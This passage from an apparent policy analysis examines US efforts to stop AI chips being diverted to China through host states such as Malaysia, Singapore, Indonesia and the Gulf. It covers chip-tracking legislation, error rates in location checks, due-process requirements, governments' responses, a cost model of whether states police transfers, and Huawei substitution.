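Congress may soon make companies supply more of this evidence. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Negotiators then included it in the annual defence bill and released the text on 8 December. As of 9 December, the defence bill still had to pass final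 votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

The version the committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose timed replies, periodic inspections or other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company might have time to move hardware before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. The wording covers chips when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them, so it doesn't clearly apply to servers already installed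 in Johor that stay there.

The chip industry has disagreed about whether the plan is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

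The campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* stresses that companies would have to prove where their chips are under the bill. This burden is reasonable for a company that wants to buy more chips, but a host government should not carry it, because it does not own the chips and may have no access to the location data. If an operator fails to account for its servers, BIS has grounds to refuse the operator's next order but has not yet learned anything about the government.

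### When 1 per cent of the alarms are false

Suppose a host state has 100,000 AI chips, all properly held, and a location check wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, producing 1,000 false alarms. If the chips are H200s, those alarms represent 15.8 million TPP of apparently missing hardware. A scheme that automatically cut off any country above 12 million TPP of transfers would penalise this state even though nobody had moved any chips.

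Now add 500 chips that smugglers really have taken to China, and suppose that the check detects 90 per cent of them. It gives 450 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so:

share of alarms that are correct = 450 ÷ (450 + 1,000) = 31 per cent

A second check with the same error rates would leave 405 correct alarms and 10 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, raising the share of correct alarms to about 98 per cent. Repeating the timing test would not achieve this, because if a data centre has a slow internet connection, the same chips will fail again. The second check should work differently, for example by having an inspector look at the chips.

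Physical checks can also mislead. According to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, failed or inconclusive end-use checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake. A missing chip may be in a repair shop, or its owner may have moved it lawfully and forgotten to update a form.

An accuser would therefore need to establish several further facts, each with its own evidence:

1. The chips are missing. An inspector has compared serial numbers with a reliable inventory and ruled out repairs and lawful moves.
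2. An adversary has them or is using them. Shipping records, seized hardware or a cloud operator's logs connect them to a particular customer.
3. The transfer broke a rule that applied at the time. For rental, this may depend on whether it took place before or after November 2026.
4. The state was at fault. Permits, messages or an ignored warning show what its officials knew or neglected to do.

A location check contributes only to the first of these, so it can justify an inspection but not a penalty. BIS can add a company to the Entity List if there is a "significant risk" that it will become involved in diversion. That standard is too low for a penalty that affects every hospital and university in a country.

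### What a fair finding requires

The United States has tried before to penalise countries for what private businesses did there, and it lost a case at the World Trade Organization partly because of its procedure. A 1989 law banned shrimp imports from countries unless they protected sea turtles from fishing nets about as well as the United States did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the law's aim but ruled against how the United States had applied it. Among other faults, the United States had given countries no formal chance to answer the case against them, no written reasons and no way to ask for a review. It changed its procedure, and in 2001 the appeals body rejected Malaysia's challenge to the revised scheme.

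A chip penalty would need similar steps. Suppose BIS believes that 400 servers have disappeared from a data centre in Johor.

Washington would first give notice to a named Malaysian official, stating which servers it meant, when it last knew where they were, which rule it thought someone had broken, and what penalty it was considering. A general complaint about smuggling would not be enough, because Malaysia could not investigate it.

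Washington would then have to share evidence that Malaysian officials could check, such as serial numbers, shipping references and the raw results of location tests, but it could withhold an informant's name. A case that depended entirely on secret intelligence might justify closer licensing checks but not a public finding against a state. An official might warn the smugglers, so the two governments could begin with a joint visit, as American and Singaporean officers did at Megaspeed.

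The time allowed for correction should depend on the task. Malaysia could secure the building and its records within days, while a criminal investigation might take months. A single 90-day deadline would be too long for the first and too short for the second. Meanwhile, BIS could hold back new shipments to the suspected operator without restricting the rest of the country.

Officials who did not make the original finding should review it, with help from technical experts who can test the location data. They should give written reasons and say what Malaysia must do to end any penalty. American courts are unlikely to review the finding, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. A company on the Entity List can ask an interagency committee to remove it, but a country has no equivalent procedure. The review should take place before a country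 cut-off begins, because even if BIS discovers a mistake and restores licences in a day, a developer with an empty data centre may already have lost its customers.

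## How host states and China have responded

The United States needs a host state's help to investigate diversion and its permission to inspect a data centre. So far host governments have offered that help under their own laws, and none has publicly defended smuggling AI chips to China. They have been much less willing to turn away Chinese companies that want to invest in local data centres or rent computing power there.

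### Malaysia's permit for AI chip exports

Malaysia has much to lose from a dispute over chips. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021, as Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, issued a directive on AI chips under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Anyone who plans to export such chips from Malaysia or ship them through it must give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips may serve a "restricted activity". MITI then decides whether the shipment may go ahead with a permit. Its list of chips largely copies the American one, according to Baker McKenzie.

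A restricted activity is work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a deal with someone who does such work. The law firm Rahmat Lim, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), concluded from a plain reading that an exporter with no reason to suspect such a link need not give notice. On that reading, the directive does not cover most of the trade that worries the US government. MITI's press statement described the directive more broadly, as a way to stop people evading controls on American chips, and later accounts often say it requires a permit for every shipment.

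| What the owner of H200 servers in Malaysia does | US rules | Malaysia's 2025 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ships them to a Chinese missile laboratory | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal | 30 days' notice, then a permit if MITI agrees |
| Ships them to a Chinese video company with no known weapons work | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal | No notice |
| Sells them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal | No notice, because the servers stay in Malaysia |
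| Rents them to a company in Shenzhen | Licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP | No notice, because the servers stay in Malaysia |

Baker McKenzie warned that some chips and servers may also be on Malaysia's ordinary list of strategic items, which need a permit regardless of their use.

Where the directive applies, the applicant must show a re-export licence from the country the chips came from, so if BIS has refused one, the application to MITI is incomplete. Malaysia can therefore stop the shipment under its own law without passing judgement on American policy. A company that deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.8 million), roughly the price of 16 eight-chip servers in 2024. A large smuggler could treat that as a business cost. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, which is a better deterrent.

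### What Malaysia did in November 2026

Malaysia's position shifted within days as the new US rule approached. On 10 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence and no formal request from a foreign government. Three days later his ministry, MITI, said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. By then bankers were telling Teoh that about half of financing deals for new data centres had stalled, and YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, had lost an eighth of its market value.

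On 18 November, two days after Washington published the rule, Johari told Reuters that operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia would inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once the United States had explained them. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports, and that anyone alleging them would have to name the company and produce the shipping manifests. By then, Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

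The next day his deputy told parliament that the review of re-exports would apply Malaysian law, which limits it to what that law forbids, as Alhadjri and Zain reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). If a trader sent servers to a Chinese video company in August 2025, the trader may have broken American rules but not Malaysian ones, unless the paperwork was false or the servers were on the strategic items list.

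After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia told data centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Some reports called this an order, but *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (CNA, 2026) describes it as advice. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MITI also described it that way. An operator that ignores the advice breaks no Malaysian law, but it risks its own supply of American chips. The advice still goes further than the US rule in one respect, because an Entity List designation restricts what suppliers may send to a company but does not by itself forbid renting it data centre space.

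#### The request for importers' names

On 1 December Johari told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", he said, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list to enforce export curbs* (2026).

The complaint is partly fair. The exporter's declaration, the licence application and Nvidia's sales records are outside Malaysia, and a customs officer may see only "servers" on a form. But Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and it does not make data centres disclose who uses them, as Teoh noted. It could impose both requirements without American help. Bloomberg estimated the imports of Megaspeed's affiliates from trade data, so Malaysian customs should be able to name at least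 the largest buyers.

A list of importers would also not settle how to treat rental. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That is some 700 megawatts, more than ten times what ByteDance's reported servers in Malaysia would need, though much of it may run ordinary cloud services without AI chips. The limit on this business came from Nvidia, which asks its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 per cent of the services they offer. Under that limit, a partner with 10,000 H200s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that now requires a US licence.

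#### What the prime minister refused

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets. He did accept what he described as an American condition that chips US companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. Malaysia had put this position to President Trump when the two leaders met in Manila, according to The Straits Times.

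Anwar was talking about chips manufactured in Malaysia. The November rule covers AI chips brought into Malaysia from abroad and does not ban Chinese investment, so a Chinese company could build a packaging plant in Penang without affecting the controls on Nvidia's servers. Anwar therefore rejected something broader than the rule requires, while his trade minister was telling data centres to obey the rule itself. The two positions would conflict only if the United States asked Malaysia to exclude Chinese companies from its data centres altogether, as Moolenaar's letter of June 2025 had suggested for America's partners.

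### Singapore's prosecutions

Singapore has gone furthest in prosecuting suspects. In February 2025, it charged three men over servers worth about $390 million. Its home affairs minister said the police had acted on a tip-off and the United States had made no request, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reported that Singapore then asked both Malaysia and the United States where the servers had ended up.

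On 1 July 2026 prosecutors added fraud charges against two of the men and charged the chief financial officer of a company involved in the case. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that police expected to add charges against the third man, including money laundering, and had barred him from selling a house worth 55 million Singapore dollars.

The charges show how a state can act against smuggling without enforcing American law. Prosecutors accuse the men of lying to Dell and Super Micro about who would use the servers. Fraud is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are, so the court does not have to decide whether US export controls are justified. Prosecutors could not use this method against a data centre that openly tells its supplier it will rent servers to Alibaba, because it works only where someone has lied.

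Singapore's customs law is similarly limited. It requires permits to export, tranship or transit goods on a strategic goods list, and other goods that may be used in weapons of mass destruction. The list follows international arrangements, so a chip added to the American list is not automatically added to Singapore's. A minister told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures, but would not tolerate companies using their association with Singapore to evade them. He also said that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, compared with the 22 per cent billed there.

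The Megaspeed case tested this position. Singapore's police questioned the company's former chief executive and restricted her travel for more than six months. The authorities found too little evidence to prosecute her and released her with a stern warning and limits on her return. On 12 November 2026 the home affairs ministry said that its American counterparts had given it limited information and assistance. Chee Wee Kiong makes the same defence in a Straits Times opinion article, *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), arguing that Singapore sought help from suppliers, the US Department of Justice and the FBI, and cannot be blamed for failing to prove facts that others would not document.

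American officials replied by pointing to the joint inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The visit shows that the two governments worked together, but it only partly answers Singapore's request for evidence about the wider chain of transactions. US investigators had requested Nvidia's records of its sales to Megaspeed the month before, and neither government has said publicly whether Singapore received them.

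Singapore and the United States have continued to cooperate despite the dispute. Singapore's digital minister discussed the case with senior officials in Washington on 12 and 13 November, and both sides agreed to keep talking, as Garekar reported in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026). On 24 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). He said Singapore's own investigation concerned Singapore's laws. The mechanism could matter more than any single prosecution if it gives Singaporean officers serial numbers and sales records before a company has moved its servers.

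### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

The Bangkok firm named in reports about diversion also had a role in Thailand's national AI plans. For this reason, Gerald Mako's Fulcrum commentary, *The US-China AI Chip War*, describes Thailand as "more exposed" than Malaysia. Thailand has had a law on trade in sensitive goods since 2019, but like Malaysia's directive, it is aimed at weapons of mass destruction, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with a company that sends servers to an online retailer.

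Indonesia has a direct link to the Megaspeed case. News reports have counted three of the blacklisted companies as Malaysian, including PT Megaspeed International, though "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. Malaysia's trade ministry recognises only two as Malaysian, and Faisal places the seven companies in four countries, including Indonesia. To penalise a state, officials in Washington would have to know which government they were holding responsible.

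Indonesia also has a rental trade. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use by an AI company in Shanghai. If each was as fast as a B200, they had a combined TPP of about 83 million, roughly seven times the level that now requires a licence. The deal came a year before the rental rule. Indonesia had promised in a July 2025 trade framework to cooperate with the United States on export controls, but that general promise did not require Indosat to refuse the customer.

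Brazil is courting the same kind of business. In December 2025 TikTok announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The November rule could help TikTok because it exempts recommender systems from its limits on rented computing power, but suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips to Brazil even if the exemption applies. Brazil is also better prepared than most host states to retaliate. A law of April 2025 lets its government suspend trade concessions and intellectual property rights in response to another country's unilateral measures, though the government would first have to decide that the chip licence requirement justified a trade dispute.

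### What the Gulf states promised in return for chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia made promises before most of the chips arrived. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the ruling family, began removing Chinese hardware in 2023, when its chief executive told the Financial Times that it could not work with both the United States and China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed a binding agreement that gave security assurances to the U.S. and Emirati governments.

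In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of all Malaysia's data centres in late 2026. According to the White House, the Emirates agreed to bring their national security regulations closer to America's, with strong protections against diversion, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. American companies would run much of the computing capacity in Abu Dhabi.

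Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States on 18 November 2025. A day later the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided both met strict security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, each company could buy about 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the basic three-year cap for a whole country under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

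American officials could obtain these promises because chip sales to the Gulf had needed a licence since 2023, so they could offer approvals in return. Most buyers in Malaysia could import the same chips without a licence until November 2026, so the officials had little to offer the Malaysian government in exchange for inspections or customer lists. Since then they have been able to offer approvals there too.

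The Gulf agreements also show how commercial interests can become part of a security agreement. An Emirati data centre in Texas gives American officials and companies a reason to keep the arrangement going but, unlike the reporting requirements, does not help BIS trace chips. If a large diversion came to light in Abu Dhabi, a president who penalised the Emirates would put that investment at risk.

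### China's objections and its own penalties

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American law applied abroad. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

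This was a stronger reply than Beijing's in June, after BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad needed licences. At that time, the commerce ministry urged Washington to correct its "wrong practices". Its remarks, carried by the state news agency in *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026), did not mention countermeasures.

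In both cases China addressed its complaint to Washington and did not threaten the host states. But in April 2025 its commerce ministry warned countries negotiating over American tariffs that China would retaliate against any deal made at its expense. In November the ministry told Malaysia it had "grave concerns" about the trade agreement in which Malaysia had promised to match US export controls.

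China's legal threats are aimed mainly at companies. In April 2026 its government issued two decrees that took effect at once:

- Decree 834 covers supply chains. A foreign company that disrupts supply to Chinese companies, or harms them through discriminatory measures, may face trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026).
- Decree 835 covers foreign laws applied outside their own territory. It lets China retaliate against companies that implement such measures, according to Debevoise's *China’s new blocking and supply chain regulations* (2026). Mondaq's *China expands its playbook* describes a "malicious entity list" that can include a company's advisers.

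China already had rules against foreign laws that stopped a Chinese company from trading normally with a company in a third country. According to the law firm Fangda, Decree 835 covers any foreign measure that breaks international law and harms Chinese interests, whether or not it affects trade with third countries. The restriction on rented computing power appears to fall under even the older, narrower rules, because it can stop a company in Hangzhou from buying a service in Johor.

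Suppose a Johor operator rents that company 1,000 H200s, enough to need a US licence. The operator may lose its future supply of Nvidia chips if it carries on without a licence, and may face Chinese penalties if it cancels the contract. Those penalties matter little to an operator with no business in China, but they could seriously harm one that buys its cooling equipment there or belongs to a group with Chinese factories.

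Debevoise said it was unclear how China would enforce either decree. The commerce ministry has since issued its first order blocking compliance with certain US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, so the powers are more than symbolic. But using them against a Malaysian data centre would have a downside for Beijing, because Chinese companies want such operators to keep accepting them as customers.

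### The objections Washington has to answer

Malaysia and Singapore say that they will investigate under their own laws. The US government needs their help with searches, but it does not strictly need them to adopt its rules, because BIS can refuse chips to a supplier or operator without any Malaysian statute. The two sides can cooperate against smuggling by using offences that the host state already recognises, such as fraud and false customs declarations. To act against rental, the host state would probably have to pass a new law, such as one requiring data centres to disclose their customers, and it would be doing so largely for the benefit of American policy.

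Unequal treatment is harder to justify. Washington says it requires licences in five countries because of the risk of diversion. Taiwan faces no such requirement, although prosecutors in the Gatekeeper smuggling case said that intermediaries had named both Taiwan and Thailand as false destinations. Singapore signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure AI supply chains, in December 2025 and came under the new requirement 11 months later. The Emirates, once the main example of a smuggling hub, won easier treatment in July 2026. Some of these differences are defensible, since Taiwan makes the chips and the Emirates gave specific assurances. BIS would have a stronger case if it published the measurements behind its judgement of risk and told each of the five governments how to get its country off the list.

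A host state could also point out that BIS may license an American exporter to sell H200s to China but presumes denial for a Malaysian reseller. Washington can correctly reply that direct sales let it cap the volume and vet the buyer, but the different treatment also keeps the business with American exporters.

Both governments have told Washington that they cannot act on information they do not have. Some of the obstacles to sharing it are legal. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, though the commerce secretary can release them in the national interest, and prosecutors need a judge's permission to share grand jury evidence with a foreign government. Washington could still hand over importers' names and serial numbers on condition that they stay secret. Even then, a local regulator would have to find out who owns each customer. Fulcrum notes that Chinese technology companies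 often hold subsidiaries through the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands or Hong Kong, and argues that many governments in the region lack the expertise to trace them. In that case, training and access to ownership records would help more than a warning.

Washington has done least to resolve the host states' objection that they want to trade with both powers. Moolenaar responded that partners must choose sides. The November rule is milder, because BIS reviews licences for rented computing power case by case and may approve some Chinese customers. If BIS approves a reasonable number, Malaysia can tell Beijing that Chinese companies remain welcome and tell Washington that Malaysian data centres obey the rule. If BIS refuses nearly all, Malaysian operators will have to start ending Chinese contracts when the period for existing business ends on 17 February 2027.

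## Whether penalties would change what states do

A host state that polices onward transfers has to pay inspectors and turn away customers. A penalty will persuade it to do so only if it expects to lose more by tolerating the trade than by policing it.

### A model of the government's choice

Suppose a government can either police onward transfers or tolerate them. Policing costs it C a year, which covers the income the country gives up and the expense of inspections and investigations. Four other quantities matter:

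- a is the chance that Washington finds the state at fault if it tolerates transfers.
- b is the chance that Washington finds it at fault even though it polices them.
- q is the chance that Washington imposes the penalty after finding fault.
- L is the loss the penalty would cause.

A government that tolerates transfers can expect to lose a × q × L. One that polices them pays C and can still expect to lose b × q × L, because inspectors miss things and accusers make mistakes. Policing is the cheaper choice if:

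C < (a − b) × q × L

The table uses invented figures, with C at $1 billion and a at 0.5 throughout.

| b | q | L | (a − b) × q × L | Does the state police? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $10 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | $10 billion | −$1 billion | No |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | $10 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | $4 billion | $1.28 billion | Yes |

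The first two rows differ only in how often Washington blames a government that tried. In the second row, policing saves the state $0.5 billion but costs it $1 billion. Punishing governments that tried and failed therefore weakens their incentive to try. With the other figures unchanged, the incentive disappears once b reaches 0.3. A harsher penalty could restore it, but at b = 0.4 the loss would have to exceed $20 billion, and Washington might hesitate to impose a penalty that large.

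In the third row, b is higher than a. This could happen under an automatic scheme, because a government that looks for smuggled chips finds more evidence against itself than one that never looks.

Better detection helps only if it distinguishes honest governments from those that allow diversion. A location check that catches more real diversion raises a, but if it also produces false alarms in honest countries, it raises b too, and the gap between them may not widen.

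Rough figures for Malaysia suggest that the invented figures are of a plausible size. If the 700 megawatts of data centre capacity said to serve the Chinese market ran all year, it would use about 6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth about $600 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Turning away every Chinese customer would put much of that revenue at risk, although other customers would take some of the space. An extra tariff of 10 percentage points would cost Malaysia roughly $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion a year, so a loss of $10 billion equals about two to four years of the tariff's cost.

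Nobody has measured a, b or q for any host state, so the model can't predict what Malaysia would do. It also treats a government as one person. In practice, the ministry that tries to attract data centres doesn't bear the losses of furniture exporters, and may keep trying even when the country as a whole would be better off if it stopped. Any Chinese retaliation against a state that polices would add to C.

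### Whether Chinese chips could replace American ones

L is smaller if a state that loses American chips can buy others. The realistic substitutes are Chinese chips, mostly from Huawei, since US rules cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. In *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, Hart (2026) expected Huawei to hold about 60 per cent of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026.

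For now, Huawei makes too few AI chips to replace American supply. Matching the computing power of ByteDance's reported site in Malaysia would take about 100,000 Huawei 910C chips, a sixth of the company's planned output for 2026. Matching the 35,000 Nvidia GB300s that Washington allowed G42 to buy would take about 166,000, more than a quarter of that output.

Those conversions use rated speeds, which overstate the 910C's performance in practice. Hart estimates that it runs language models at 60 to 70 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. With the 4-bit numbers that newer chips use to save time, it reaches about a seventh of the B300's speed. A country that switched would need more buildings and electricity for the same work, and would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

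There is little experience of building large data centres with Chinese-made chips. In April 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* that the largest data centre using such chips reportedly held only 9,000 of them, about 1 per cent of the size of the largest American one.

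Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is partly because Nvidia can sell so little there. Strong demand in China leaves Huawei with fewer chips to export.

Huawei's exports of its Ascend AI chips have mostly remained plans. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of the chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that in June 2026 the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America was still only considering using them there. By September Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

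Critics of a cut-off object that it would hand these markets to Huawei. A good short-term reply is that China has no Ascend chips to spare, so every one that goes to Johor is one that a company in China can't have. But if the Johor data centre then rented its Ascend chips to ByteDance, China would have lost nothing, and the United States could no longer threaten to withhold new chips from the operator. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone using certain Ascend chips, in any country, might be breaking US export rules. The warning should deter a bank with American business more than a state that has already lost its American chips.

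The objection will get stronger if Huawei's output grows. Huawei plans to launch two new AI chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A host state deciding whether to give way would consider what it could buy in two or three years, when its next data centres open. L therefore depends partly on Huawei's forecasts and on whether host states believe them.

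### Whether Washington would impose the penalty

US presidents have usually spared states they needed, even under laws meant to compel penalties, so host states have reason to think q is low. They also know that penalties would put US interests at risk, from military access in Singapore to Emirati investment in the United States.

One answer is to threaten a smaller penalty that is more likely to be used. In the last two rows of the table, a $10 billion penalty with a one-in-five chance of being used does not change what the state does, but a $4 billion penalty with a four-in-five chance does. A one-year presumption of denial for the newest chips would be easier to carry out than a total cut-off with tariffs, and it would leave harsher penalties to threaten later.

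Congress could also make the penalty automatic. It tried something close to that in 2010, but presidents never made the finding that would have triggered the penalty. A law could have someone else make the finding, such as an independent panel, but the president would still control the agencies that supply the panel's evidence.

Host states can also watch how Washington treats its own officials and companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster. In November 2026 House Democrats asked for records on whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A government that Washington accuses of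 laxity would certainly bring up both, although hurrying a lawful licence is different from overlooking smuggling and the inquiry has not yet established anything.

### Licensed H200 sales to China

The harder problem for Washington is that it has itself been allowing sales of some of the same chips to China. The January 2026 rule caps the volume of H200 exports and sets several other conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places and certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China and are subject to a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

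Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200, but Beijing was slow to let the chips in. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips and that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is the obvious place to put them, since US rules count it as part of China.

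By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and had since stopped shipping them, but it gave no reason for stopping.

These figures don't fit together well. At $25,000 to $37,500 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 64,000 to 96,000 H200s. Nvidia had delivered almost nothing in earlier quarters, so either it has not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong amount to more than four times the median estimate of all chips smuggled into China in 2024.

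A Malaysian official could reasonably ask why an operator in Johor needs permission to rent 1,000 H200s to ByteDance when Washington has agreed to let ByteDance buy up to 100,000. Washington can reply that it controls the buyer and the volume in a direct sale. It can also reply that ByteDance was reportedly using newer chips in Malaysia, B200s, which BIS still presumes it will not license to China.

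The United States could make its demand on host states more consistent by penalising them only for transfers of chips that it refuses to sell to China, such as the B200. An operator renting out H200s without a licence would still face penalties, but its government would not.

Washington can't easily dispel the worry that it will change its mind again. President Trump allowed the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping. A host government that angered Beijing by turning away Chinese customers could find a year later that Washington had traded the rule away. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the limits into law. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, and negotiators have put the act into the annual defence bill.

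The licensed sales may also reduce smuggling a little. A company that can buy H200s legally has no reason to pay a smuggler extra for them, so smuggling is less profitable and a host state gives up less by stopping it. Beijing's import limits have the opposite effect, because if ByteDance can't bring its chips into China, it has more reason to rent computing power in Johor.

### States with leverage of their own

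The United States treats states differently when it needs their machines for its own chip supply, as a 2026 dispute with the Netherlands and Japan shows. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 2 April, concerns chipmaking equipment. McGuire (2025) told Congress that these tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. A country without them can't make many advanced chips, even if it has good chip designers.

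The bill would bar American companies from selling or servicing advanced chipmaking tools at Chinese-controlled factories in China. Allies would then have 150 days to match the restrictions. If an ally did not, according to FDD, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to its machines through the foreign direct product rule.

The MATCH Act would end the Dutch government's power to decide what ASML may sell, without imposing a tariff on the Netherlands or cutting off chips. This design avoids two weaknesses in the model, because Washington would not have to prove that the Dutch government was at fault, and the department would have to act once the deadline passed.

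The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government also cited the economic risk to ASML (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*). China supplied nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, and *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

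ASML's finance chief argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. But Beijing has already subsidised its chip industry heavily for nearly a decade, FDD noted, and Chinese companies still can't make the most advanced chips in large numbers. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued that people exaggerated the damage earlier controls did to revenue, because American toolmakers were thriving two years after the controls began. ASML may not fare as well under the new bill, because Chinese factories could still buy a great deal of equipment under the earlier controls, and the bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold.

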